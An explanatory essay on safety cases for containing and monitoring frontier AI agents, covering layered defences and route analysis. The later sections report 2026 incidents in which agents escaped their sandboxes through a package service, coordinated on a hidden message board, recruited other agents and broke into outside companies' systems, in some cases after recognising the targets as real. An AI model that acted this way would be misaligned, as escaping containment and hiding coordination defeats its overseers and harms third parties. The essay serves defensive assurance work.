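# Assurance arguments for the containment and monitoring of frontier AI agents

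## Safety cases and the layers around an AI agent

A safety case, or assurance argument, is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways write safety cases to show regulators that they have found the ways their systems could hurt people and have dealt with them well enough. Since 2024, researchers have been adapting the method to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Some of these models work as agents, meaning they pursue a task over many steps by running code and using tools.

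An agent that can run code and is capable enough can attack the computers around it. Developers therefore use containment, meaning all the measures that limit what an agent can reach or change, whatever it tries. They also add monitors, which read the agent's actions, reasoning or internal activity and raise an alert or stop the run. A safety case for such an agent has to define what counts as enough protection and show that these measures together provide it.

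### Claim, argument and evidence

Suppose a family with a garden pond is expecting a two-year-old visitor for the afternoon. Their claim is that the child will not fall into the pond. They can't observe that in advance, so they break it into statements they can check: the child can get to the pond only by climbing the fence or opening the gate, he cannot climb the fence, and he cannot open the gate. The argument is that if these statements are true, he cannot get to the pond. The evidence comes from measuring the fence and pulling hard on the latch.

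The evidence is of little use without the argument, which people are tempted to skip. A sound latch helps show that a child is safe from drowning only if there is no other way in. Once the family has written that premise down, someone can check it by walking round the garden and find the gap behind the shed. Engineers call such a gap a defeater, meaning a specific reason why a claim might be false or why its evidence might not support it. A garden chair left against the fence is also a defeater, even though the measurement of the fence is still correct. The whole case holds only for the stated use and environment, so a case made for a two-year-old this afternoon does not cover his six-year-old sister.

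If an adult also sits by the water, the family has added a layer, a safeguard meant to stop or limit harm when others have failed. A demand is an occasion when a layer has to work, such as when the child pushes the gate or an agent tries to reach a forbidden network. The probability of failure on demand is the share of demands on which a layer fails, so the figure is 2 per cent for a latch that gives way on one push in fifty.

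Real safety cases run to hundreds of pages, and most writers draw the main structure as a diagram in goal structuring notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. A rectangle holds a claim, which the notation calls a goal. A parallelogram below it holds the strategy for splitting the claim into smaller ones, which sit in rectangles below that. Each branch ends in a circle containing a piece of evidence. At each step down the tree, the reader asks why anyone should believe the box above. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) draws the top of such a tree for AI. The upper claim is that a developer's AI systems will not cause a catastrophe. The strategy is to go through the unacceptable outcomes, and one of the smaller claims is that the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) will not leave the server. The paper also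 allows the writer to put a probability on each box and combine the probabilities into an overall estimate of risk. A tree with no reasoning between a claim and its evidence is a warning sign. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) found that fault in a published AI template, which placed evidence directly under the claim that a system posed no risk of novel cyberattacks.

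### Where the method comes from

The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, eight years after the reactor fire at Windscale. The offshore oil industry adopted them after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. *Preventing avoidable harm* (The Clinical Services Journal, 2013) lists the privatisation of Britain's railways as another cause of their adoption, because it split responsibility for safety among many firms that had to justify themselves to one another. Civil aviation, defence and car-making also took up the method. Engineers have long applied it to software too. In *Safety and Assurance Cases*, Bloomfield and Bishop credit the nuclear industry with a major influence on how engineers assure safety-related computer systems, and trace that history from the late 1970s.

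These industries moved away from checklists. Under a prescriptive regime, the regulator lists required measures and an inspector confirms that each is in place. A plant can meet every requirement and still explode, because the list covers only what its writers foresaw. Under a goal-setting regime, the parties agree on an acceptable level of safety, and the operator has to show how its particular plant reaches it.

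A safety case for an AI agent has to state what the monitor will catch once the sandbox has failed, how often it will miss, and whether an agent that has broken the sandbox can also tamper with the monitor. A checklist would cover only whether a sandbox and a monitor exist.

Checklists are quick to inspect and hard to argue around. Clymer and colleagues wanted regulators to turn safety cases into hard standards where appropriate, to improve accountability. Feakins and colleagues object that a standard is static, while engineers revise a safety case throughout a system's life. This objection is important for agents, since each new model may find ways around a safeguard that the last one missed. But a fixed rule can still be a premise in a safety case, and "no live internet during training" could be one.

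A safety case in the older industries also begins with the design and ends only when the operator takes the system out of service. Feakins and colleagues give the example of aircraft, where the case for flying rests on design decisions made over years to reduce the chance of harm. Tests, such as those of what a bird does to a propeller, are one step among many.

### The layers around an agent

OpenAI has described its own layers in some detail, largely because its sandbox failed in July 2026, when a group of its agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI concluded in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. It now refers to defence in depth, which uses several layers to reduce the dependence on any one of them.

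The innermost layer is the sandbox, a restricted space in which the agent's code runs with limited privileges. For instance, the code might be allowed to read and write files only in its own folder. The sandbox runs inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that has its own operating system and shares a physical machine with other virtual machines. Code that escapes the sandbox must still escape the virtual machine to reach the physical one.

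The next layer is the network perimeter, a set of rules about which machines may exchange traffic. OpenAI uses network and cloud perimeters to cut its entire research cluster off from the internet. It holds that responsible developers should train frontier models without live internet access, given the present state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. OpenAI also red-teams its safeguards, which means testing them by trying to defeat them. Teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the internet, cross security boundaries, or communicate with agents they should be isolated from.

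Credentials and access roles determine what an agent may do on the machines it can legitimately reach. A credential is a password, key or token that proves who is asking, and a role is the set of permissions that goes with it. Standing privileges, which stay in force whether or not the current task needs them, are dangerous because an agent that gets hold of an account with them inherits them all. OpenAI has cut these privileges back since July, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Other access controls were developed to stop people from stealing model weights. Anthropic's May 2025 report on its ASL-3 safeguards lists two-party authorisation, which prevents one person from completing a sensitive action alone, and controls on outgoing bandwidth, which make it slow to copy out a very large file. Either would also hinder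 an agent that had taken over an employee's account.

All of these controls are software-defined, meaning that code or configuration enforces them and someone can change them without touching any equipment. This makes them easy to improve but also to get wrong.

The monitor does not block actions itself, but it can detect when another safeguard has failed to block one. Help Net Security reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's version uses classifiers to inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the word or word fragment a model produces at each step. The classifiers pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine tool use, the available reasoning and the full sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destruction or attempts to get round safeguards. OpenAI estimates that this adds 20 per cent to the computing cost of the monitored activity.

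The full sequence of actions matters because a long task can go wrong through steps that each look harmless. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long-running tasks failed, during limited internal use, in ways that earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access to the model and added monitoring of whole trajectories before restoring access. Persistence gives a model more opportunities to take unwanted actions, so a long-running agent places more demands on every layer around it.

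Human responders are the next layer after the monitor. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For a likely violation of a critical boundary, the staff on duty should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This default puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the run to continue.

Shutdown is the last layer. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a Chinese report on OpenAI's November post, describes Control Room, a system that stops further model output from a research workload within 35 seconds of the command. OpenAI built it into the servers that run the models so that shutdown does not depend on each research team writing its own off switch.

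Developers also rely on alignment, the effort to train a model to act as they intend. Alignment concerns the agent itself rather than the barriers around it, and how much developers rely on it depends on the setting. OpenAI relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is least sure of a model's alignment. Once employees use the model for practical work, it may have access to the wider internet, workplace chat and code repositories, and the company then relies more on alignment and on controls built into the product. An argument that supports a training run therefore does not apply to internal use of the same model.

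### How the method reached AI

Clymer and colleagues published their framework in March 2024, when developers had begun to promise evidence of safety without saying what that evidence would be. It has six steps. The developer defines the systems and the decision at issue, specifies the unacceptable outcomes, and justifies its assumptions about the setting, for example that the weights are secure against human thieves. It then divides the whole system into subsystems, such as one agent together with its monitor, assesses the risk from each alone, and assesses the risk from their interactions. The conclusion is that the probability of a catastrophe over a stated period is below a threshold (their example is 0.1 per cent).

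Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments into four kinds. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the AI could not cause a catastrophe even without restrictions. In a control argument, the developer accepts that it might, but claims that the measures around it prevent this. Trustworthiness arguments rely on the model's consistently good behaviour, and deference arguments rely on the judgment of AI advisers that have themselves been found credible. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move through these in order as models grew stronger, and the first move has now come in cybersecurity. In August 2026 OpenAI determined that Astra, then its upcoming model, might have critical capabilities in that field, which means it can no longer rely on an inability argument there.

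The safety case for a contained agent is mainly a control argument, which lists the restrictions on the agent and is meant to show that it cannot evade them. The argument rests on the deliberately harsh assumption that some of the models will pursue the best strategy available to them for causing harm. A red team has to find those strategies and show that they fail. The red team is the weak point, because it will not think of everything and must argue that it is at least competitive with the attacker.

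In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (October 2024), Buhl and colleagues described the duty more broadly, saying developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. The UK government's AI Security Institute started a research programme on safety cases the same year, and its researchers later wrote templates, including a sketch of a control argument.

Anthropic's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024) addresses a harder situation. ASL-4 was the company's label for a future level of capability, and in the sketches, a developer cannot rule out that its model can deceive its testers and undermine its monitors. Such a model could also sabotage the tests that would normally settle the question. One sketch relies on reading the model's internals, another on control, and the third on analyzing what the model's training gave it incentives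 to do.

The sketch based on internals shows what a claim about a monitor might require. Researchers would identify patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts such as deception or harmful planning, and the session would end when the strongest of these appeared. As evidence, the developer would build three deliberately misaligned models and check that the patterns appeared every time one of them misbehaved. The developer would never use the patterns in training, because a model trained against them might learn to misbehave without producing them. All the evidence in the sketch is hypothetical, and its author judged that none of the three sketches fully dealt with the risk of sabotage.

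These early proposals mostly concerned the decision to release a model, a limitation that Feakins and colleagues criticised in March 2026. The July break-in came out of a research environment, before any release. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) said that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. The company described full safety cases as still an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The accompanying guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* (2026) pointed out.

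By 18 November OpenAI was listing safety cases among the processes it had introduced. On 30 November it proposed a similar burden of proof for the whole industry, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Under the proposal, developers would demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and the first threshold would depend on whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

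Outside assessors will check some of the supporting claims. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz describes agreements OpenAI signed in November with four assessors, whose work would complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers, whether strong tests can elicit subversion, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

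## Turning "the agent is contained" into claims that can be checked

The statement "the agent is contained" is too vague to check because it doesn't specify which agent, what harm it might do, or how often the containment may fail.

Suppose a developer trains coding agents in an offline cluster, a group of computers with no internet connection. Each agent writes and runs programs inside its own virtual machine. A network perimeter surrounds the cluster, and a monitor reads what the agents do and can shut down any job. The developer's target is at most one harmful escape per million demands. By the developer's definition, a harmful escape occurs when an agent's work changes or damages something outside the cluster, or carries data out of it, without permission. A demand is any occasion when a harmful escape would occur if no layer of protection stopped it, whether or not the agent is trying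 to get out.

The target limits escapes per demand, so the number of demands determines how often it allows an escape. At a thousand demands a day, it allows one harmful escape in a little under three years. Large projects could place many more demands on the layers. OpenAI has put 10,000 agents to work together on one mathematical problem, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese report on the company's November post. If each of those agents placed ten demands a day, the same target would allow an escape every ten days. The developer therefore also has to estimate the number of demands and decide whether it can accept the resulting escape rate.

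### The argument written out

- Claim 0. During this training run, at most one demand in a million ends in a harmful escape.
  - Claim 1. The definition of a harmful escape covers everything that must not happen.
  - Claim 2. An agent can affect the outside only by these five routes:
    - 2.1 crossing the perimeter directly, from inside its virtual machine or after breaking out of it
    - 2.2 using a service that it has permission to use
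    - 2.3 leaving files in shared storage
    - 2.4 having trusted software run its code
    - 2.5 producing work that people act on
  - Claim 3. On each route, a layer blocks the agent.
    - 3.1 The layer is installed.
    - 3.2 The layer works against this model.
    - 3.3 The layer stays in place until the run ends.
  - Claim 4. If the layer on a route fails, the monitor notices and the shutdown takes effect before any harm is done.
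  - Claim 5. Over all the routes together, the remaining failures come to no more than one in a million demands.

The developer can get claim 1 wrong by leaving something out. For example, the trained model leaves the cluster when the run ends, and any bad behaviour it has learned leaves with it, past all three layers. The definition above excludes this case because the model leaves with permission, so a separate safety case has to cover it. OpenAI requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before a model moves from research to use by employees.

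Claims 3.1 to 3.3 apply to each route separately, so five routes produce fifteen smaller claims. For the perimeter on the direct route, the developer can show that it is installed by copying the rules now in force from the network equipment and comparing them with the approved ones. Showing that it works requires a red team to attack it with a model at least as capable as the one in training. To show that it stays in place, the developer can run a harmless program inside the cluster that tries to reach a forbidden address every few minutes. If an attempt succeeds, somebody has changed the perimeter.

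OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a real mechanism for the response in claim 4. Each research job has an identification number (Raj 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*). Before the servers that run the model produce any output for a job, they check with Control Room whether that job may continue. Once someone has stopped the job, the servers produce no more output for it. If Control Room itself breaks down, they produce no output for any job, so a fault in the shutdown system also stops the agents.

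This design supports the claim that the model will stop producing output, but it doesn't show that the harm will stop too. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the research process may keep running after it loses access to the model, so a program the agent started a minute earlier could still be active. The tree therefore needs a further claim that something also ends those programs. CIOL also reports that OpenAI has published no independent test results for Control Room and has not disclosed how many jobs it has stopped or how many of those stops were false alarms.

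### Whether the list of routes is complete

Claim 2 is the hardest to support because it also concerns routes that nobody has thought of. For the other claims, the developer can examine a rule, a log or a machine.

Omitting even a rarely used route can make the developer miss its target. Suppose the list leaves out a sixth route, which has no layer across it, and ten demands in every million go that way. All ten end in harmful escapes, which is ten times the target even if the layers on the other routes never fail. The share is also likely to grow, because an agent that cannot get out one way may try another. Strengthening the layers on the listed routes can therefore push more demands onto the unlisted one.

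The monitor gives some protection here because it checks the agent's actions whatever route they take. 日本時事新聞 reports that in September, OpenAI's monitor caught an agent using a route the company had overlooked. But the developer cannot count on the monitor to catch the agent on every overlooked route, because the monitor's designers also had to decide what it should look for.

Most people think of the direct route. The other four are easier to miss because, in each, someone or something with permission carries out the action.

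Coding agents need packages of reusable code, so an offline cluster has a service that stores copies of them. If that service can fetch a missing package from the internet, any agent that asks for one can cause traffic to cross the perimeter, even though the service is working correctly and the agent has permission to use it. For every such service, the developer has to find out what it can reach and what an agent can get it to do. OpenAI's September guidelines include this step. The Indian Express quotes an instruction in them to red-team every service the model could touch during training, with an internet cache as the example.

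Shared storage lets agents in separate virtual machines exchange messages through files, as OpenAI's agents did in July through a shared package service. Files also outlast the agent that wrote them, so a job with wider permissions may open them after the developer has shut down the original job.

Trusted software can give an agent a way out of containment when it runs code the agent has written. In the example, a grading program has to run each agent's code to see whether it passes the tests. If the grader sits outside the virtual machine, the agent's code also runs outside it, with the grader's privileges, even though the agent never broke out. Ziv Karliner, who heads the security firm Pillar Security, wrote in SC Media that his researchers had presented seven case studies of this general kind, all involving popular coding tools. He concludes that the boundary has to include every system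 that can receive, trust or act on an agent's output. His firm has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the grading example supports it.

People can also carry an agent's work out of containment. A researcher who likes a tool that an agent has written may copy it onto a laptop with an internet connection. Doing so breaches neither the virtual machine nor the perimeter. The monitor might flag the tool as dangerous, but shutting down the job would not bring the file back. So the developer in the example has no layer that blocks this route, and might not have noticed the gap without writing out the tree.

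The developer could fix this by making people part of the perimeter. Files would leave the cluster only through a single export point, which would let out test scores and the finished model but no code written by agents. Researchers would find this inconvenient, and some would look for ways around it, so the developer would need evidence that the rule stays in place.

Where people must use an agent's work, a developer can separate proposing an action from carrying it out. In Karliner's example, an agent that reconciles invoices may suggest corrections, but changing a supplier's bank details takes a separate authorisation. The person who authorises the change is then a layer of containment, and the safety case needs evidence that this person reads the requests before approving them.

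### Searching for missing routes

Engineers in other industries have developed systematic methods for finding hazards. One is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT. Some older methods concentrate on parts that break, but STPA also covers accidents in which every part works as intended. This makes it suitable for analyzing permitted services and trusted software.

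An analyst using STPA on the example would begin with the losses to prevent and the states that could lead to them. One such state is "code written by an agent is running on a computer that can reach the internet". This counts as a hazard even if the code has done nothing yet.

The analyst then draws the system as a set of controllers and the things they control. The diagram has boxes for the researchers, the scheduler that starts jobs, the agents, the package service, the grader and the monitor. Arrows show every command passed between them and all the information returned. Any arrow that leads away from an agent is a possible route.

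Next, the analyst asks how each command could be unsafe. STPA has four standard cases to check: nobody gives the command; someone gives it when it is unsafe; it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order; or its effect ends too soon or goes on too long.

The scheduler's command to the grader to run an agent's code is one arrow in the diagram, and it gives rise to three possible defeaters. The command is unsafe if the grader is outside a virtual machine at the time. It comes too early if the monitor has not started reading. It lasts too long if the agent's program is still running after the grader has recorded the score.

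The last step is to work out how each of these could happen. For example, an engineer might have moved the grader out of its virtual machine to speed it up and not updated the records. The developer can check for that and add the check to the evidence that the layer stays in place.

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, a team instead applies a list of words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to each flow in a plant. A team applying "reverse" to packages would ask whether an agent can put files into the service as well as take them out. It would then have found the message board that OpenAI's agents used in July, though the right word is much easier to pick in hindsight.

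Both methods rely on a diagram, so they will miss any connection that the people who drew it forgot. The developer can reduce this risk by comparing the diagram with records of actual network traffic and by having a red team attack the real system. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists new paths to the internet among its red-teaming agents' findings. A developer needs both analysis and red-teaming, because a red team finds only the routes it is skilled enough to find, while an analyst can spot a route that no existing agent could use.

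Another approach is to write a list of exit routes that is complete by definition. Anything that leaves the cluster must travel over a connection, on a device that someone carries, or in someone's memory. But "nothing harmful leaves over a connection" is a very broad claim, and the developer still has to break it down into services, storage and software, where it can miss something again. The short list helps most when the cluster is in one building and an inspector can count the cables. In a cloud data centre, configuration settings determine what is connected, so an inspector's count of connections may be out of date by the next day.

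Removing routes is often easier than proving that the list includes them all. A developer that removes a shared service no longer has to make any claims about that service. Help Net Security reported that since July, OpenAI has removed shared services that might be vulnerable and restored a more limited way for models to run code.

None of these methods proves that the list is complete, and evidence of its completeness goes out of date. OpenAI gives "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" as the reason safety cases are harder for AI than for aviation. A stronger model may be able to use a connection that was useless to the previous one, so the developer has to repeat the search for each new model.

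OpenAI's September guidelines include an item called "residual risk completeness". In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz responded that he still worries about "the enumeration pattern". He is right to worry if a developer only lists risks. In the example, the list is useful mainly because it gives other people something specific to challenge.

### Three claims that people confuse

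A containment claim can be that a layer exists ("the cluster has a network perimeter"), that the layer works ("the perimeter stops this model"), or that the protection is sufficient ("the three layers together keep harmful escapes below one in a million demands"). People often give evidence for one of these claims and then assert another.

A configuration record can show that the perimeter exists but not that it works, because the rules may contain a mistake that a capable agent would find. Karliner similarly distinguishes telling an agent not to do something from having a control that prevents it. He wants developers to confirm that the control stops attempted violations.

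Even a good test supports a claim about only one model at one time. During training, the model changes from week to week and is meant to become more capable. If a red team uses the 1 October version to attack the perimeter and finds no weaknesses, that result does not cover the 31 October version. The September guidelines partly address this by telling developers to red-team with checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. SC Media reported Karliner's broader advice to repeat the relevant tests whenever the model, its tools or its permissions change materially.

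Even if each layer works, the developer has to argue that the layers together are sufficient. That argument requires a failure rate for each layer and a reason to believe that the layers fail independently. If the same administrator account controls both the virtual machines and the perimeter, an agent that takes over the account gets past both, and testing each layer separately would not reveal this shared weakness.

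The same confusion can arise over safety cases. OpenAI requires every research job in which a model acts as an agent to be linked to an approved safety case, according to Raj. The rule is sensible, but a valid link shows only that a document exists and that someone approved it. Its argument may still be poor, as in the template that Feakins and colleagues criticised.

### OpenAI's guidelines and layers on the tree

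Most of the items in OpenAI's September guidelines, such as "Red-team every service," are instructions rather than claims or evidence. If someone follows that instruction, the test results are evidence that might support the claim that no service gives an agent a way out. If the red team found nothing, the developer must then explain why it would have found a way out if there were one.

In November OpenAI described four layers of protection, which 日本時事新聞 lists as alignment, security and sandboxing, safeguards that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring and response. In the invented cluster, the virtual machines and perimeter belong to security and sandboxing, and the monitor and its shutdown mechanism belong to monitoring and response.

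A well-aligned model tries to escape less often, so it places fewer demands on the other layers and the developer should expect fewer escapes in a year. Alignment does not change the perimeter's probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the perimeter fails to stop an attempt when one occurs.

The table shows where the main items fit and what a developer would have to add.

| Item | Kind of statement | Place in the tree | What the argument still needs |
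|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team the sandbox, perimeter and services (September) | Instruction that produces evidence | Claim 3.2 | A reason to think the red team is as good as the agent |
| Track whether models recognise tests (September) | Instruction that produces evidence about other evidence | Claim 3.2 | A rule for discounting tests that the model recognised |
| Store transcripts so that nobody can alter them (September) | Instruction that protects evidence | Claim 4 | Evidence that the transcripts record everything the agent did |
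| Residual risk completeness (September) | Heading for a claim | Claim 2 | A method of searching for missing routes |
| Alignment (September and November) | Claim about the model | The expected number of demands | An estimate of how many demands remain |
| Security and sandboxing (November) | Claim that layers exist | Claim 3.1 | Tests against the current model |
| Blocking safeguards (November) | Claim that a layer exists | None in the offline example | A list of the routes that they block |
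| Monitoring and response (September and November) | Claim that a layer exists | Claim 4 | Evidence that the stop comes before the harm |
| Other layers help if one fails (November) | Claim that the layers suffice | Claim 5 | Failure rates and evidence of independence |

A model's ability to recognise tests could undermine the red-team results. When the developer uses its own model as the attacker, the result means little if the model detected the test and held back. The Indian Express reports that the guidelines ask developers to track test recognition and set thresholds at which it would block progress.

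The guidelines also call for "pre-mortems", in which staff imagine that the run has gone wrong and explain why. These produce defeaters, and the safety case should record an answer to each one. Senior leaders must also give their approval, and Mowshowitz lists them as the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Their approval isn't evidence that the perimeter works, but it makes them responsible for asking to see that evidence.

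NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised* reports that OpenAI's October account of its monitoring also refers to four layers. These are successive stages of a single monitor, from a quick screening to a detailed investigation, so they count as one layer in the tree.

The tree for the offline cluster would not suit the next stage, when employees use the model for work that needs the connections the developer blocked during training. Claim 2 would become a very long list of routes, and for most of them the developer would have to show that the agent uses its access properly, which is much harder than showing that it has no access. According to 日本時事新聞, one of OpenAI's measures for this stage is Auto-Review, which checks the actions of its coding agent, Codex, and refers any that look dangerous back to the employee, who therefore becomes one of the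 layers of defence.

Mowshowitz thinks that carrying out the whole September list would put OpenAI far ahead of where the field is today, but would still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would most like to add a rule that an attempt counts as a misalignment incident even if a safeguard prevents it or the model abandons it for strategic reasons. The developer in the example also needs such a rule because its target is one harmful escape per million demands, and it cannot know how many demands there were if it records only the escapes.

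## Which premises failed in the containment incidents of 2026

In 2026, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each broke into the systems of outside organisations during tests of their hacking skill. The people running the tests believed the agents could not reach the open internet. A safety case would have had to state that belief as a premise, along with several others that also proved false.

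### The package service that led outside

OpenAI's test environment gave agents no direct connection to the internet, but they could fetch packages from an internal service. When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the incident on 21 July, it described the environment as "highly isolated" and package installation as the only permitted use of the network. The premise was that agents could not get out through the package service.

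That premise had failed by May, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to fill in a spreadsheet using documents stored online. It couldn't access them, so it attacked the package service to try to reach the internet. The attack failed but left a file on the service. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing protein database left a note there asking other agents to upload it. By 26 May, agents had found a flaw that let them use the service as a relay to the internet.

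On 26 June, agents in a hacking evaluation used a different flaw to gain administrator rights over the service, and they kept using those rights until it broke down under their traffic on 4 July. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service started running.

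From 10 to 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face by exploiting flaws in its systems and using login credentials they had found exposed on the internet. They ran code on 41 of the production workers that serve its datasets, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to a cluster. An internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part.

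The rebuild added the false premise that repairing the service left agents no way out. Fixing one flaw is little evidence that no others remain, and the agents soon found another. They had also had practice. OpenAI reports that the research model had trained during the weeks when the message board and the route to the internet were open. In one of the training runs behind the model, agents probed the surrounding infrastructure increasingly often, and this sometimes earned them a reward.

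OpenAI had also unintentionally given the agents a reason to look for a way out of containment. The evaluation, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks that test whether a model can turn a known software weakness into a working attack. Of these, 198 have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's internal tests. Those tasks make up 22 per cent of the evaluation but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another on the package service. An agent with no honest way to finish a task is more likely to try to get out of containment, so a developer that assumes every task is solvable will underestimate how often agents will try.

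### Separate runs that could communicate

OpenAI meant each of the tens of thousands of agents it launched to work alone. The best evidence that they did not is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research. Roughly 1,200 of the agents found a shared message board on the package service and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

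As METR understands it, the agents needed only the permissions for installing packages to set up the board, because the product was not designed to stop its users from communicating. OpenAI had given the agents a shared credential for the service in May. It withdrew the credential in the July rebuild, and the agents began writing their messages in folder names. The safety of the design depended on the agents having no way to write to the service, but OpenAI had removed only one.

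Communication between agents changes what a test of the sandbox can show. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way out. If they work alone, the developer should expect about one escape. If they can share what they learn, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one finds a way out and all 1,000 can use it. Something like this happened on 10 July, when one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the others.

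The agents also cooperated with each other. METR found that some ran experiments likely to ruin their own task because the result would help the group, and that others looked for recruits among agents with little left to lose. A red team that tests a sandbox with one agent at a time will not detect this cooperation.

METR and OpenAI disagree about what the agents were looking for at Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were trying to cheat by finding the solutions. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they expected the scorer to check whether they had obtained them honestly. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's scorer made no such check. The remedy depends on which account is right. If METR's is, keeping the solutions out of reach would not have removed the agents' motive, which came from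 a mistaken idea about scoring.

METR's independence had limits. OpenAI set the dates and could remove non-public information from the published report, and the two sides agreed on seven questions to investigate. Three investigators spent six days on the premises and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and it states that the report notes every removal that was important to its conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report still called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that American transport accident investigators have.

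### Warnings that did not stop the evaluation

A safety case that includes a monitor usually assumes that someone will stop the run after a serious alarm. OpenAI's staff had several chances to do so.

Around 26 May, an internal team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool detected a port sweep, an attempt to find which services on a network respond. The responders traced it to the hacking evaluation and saw that the agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way into the network. The staff on call advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. Two weeks later, agents from the same kind of evaluation were inside Hugging Face's systems.

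The monitor worked on 27 June, and the people who investigated its alert understood most of what they saw, but the decision that followed was the failure. OpenAI does not explain the advice, but staff who are testing a model's hacking skill may find it easy to excuse hostile-looking traffic. The alert on 5 July led staff to shut down the package service. Even then, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand why the message board mattered, and the evaluations restarted two days later.

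Nobody at OpenAI connected the agents with an attack until after Hugging Face published news of the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI staff to make the connection on 20 July, twelve days after the agents had got back onto the internet. OpenAI believes its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

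OpenAI is the only source for the account of 27 June. METR's investigators read almost nothing from before 7 July and were not asked to assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards were. However, the admission is embarrassing for OpenAI, which makes it easier to believe.

### A boundary that nobody had tested

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents. All three happened in environments run by Irregular, a company that builds and helps run hacking tests. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open without either company's knowledge.

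In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. The two organisations that Anthropic was initially able to reach had not noticed the activity.

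Claude had no barrier to defeat in any of these cases. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had been relying largely on a single layer, the configuration of the environment. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI had switched off the safeguards they put on public models to measure what the models could do without them. This is a reasonable way to measure capability, but it removes layers of protection when the agent is trying hardest to break into something.

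A program that tried to open an outside web page from the test machine would have exposed the problem in seconds. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation. A contract or an assurance from a partner can be evidence that someone intended to close the connection, but only trying to use the connection shows whether it is closed.

Anthropic first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, because Claude's written reasoning treated the real systems as part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic withdrew that judgment. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and edited its input to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised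 that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway. A developer therefore cannot rely on the model as a second layer of protection that will notice the mistake and stop.

The wording of the instructions may have made this worse. "You do not have internet access" is a claim about the environment that becomes false if someone leaves a connection open. Anthropic now recommends instructions such as "You should not access the internet", which still apply if the configuration fails.

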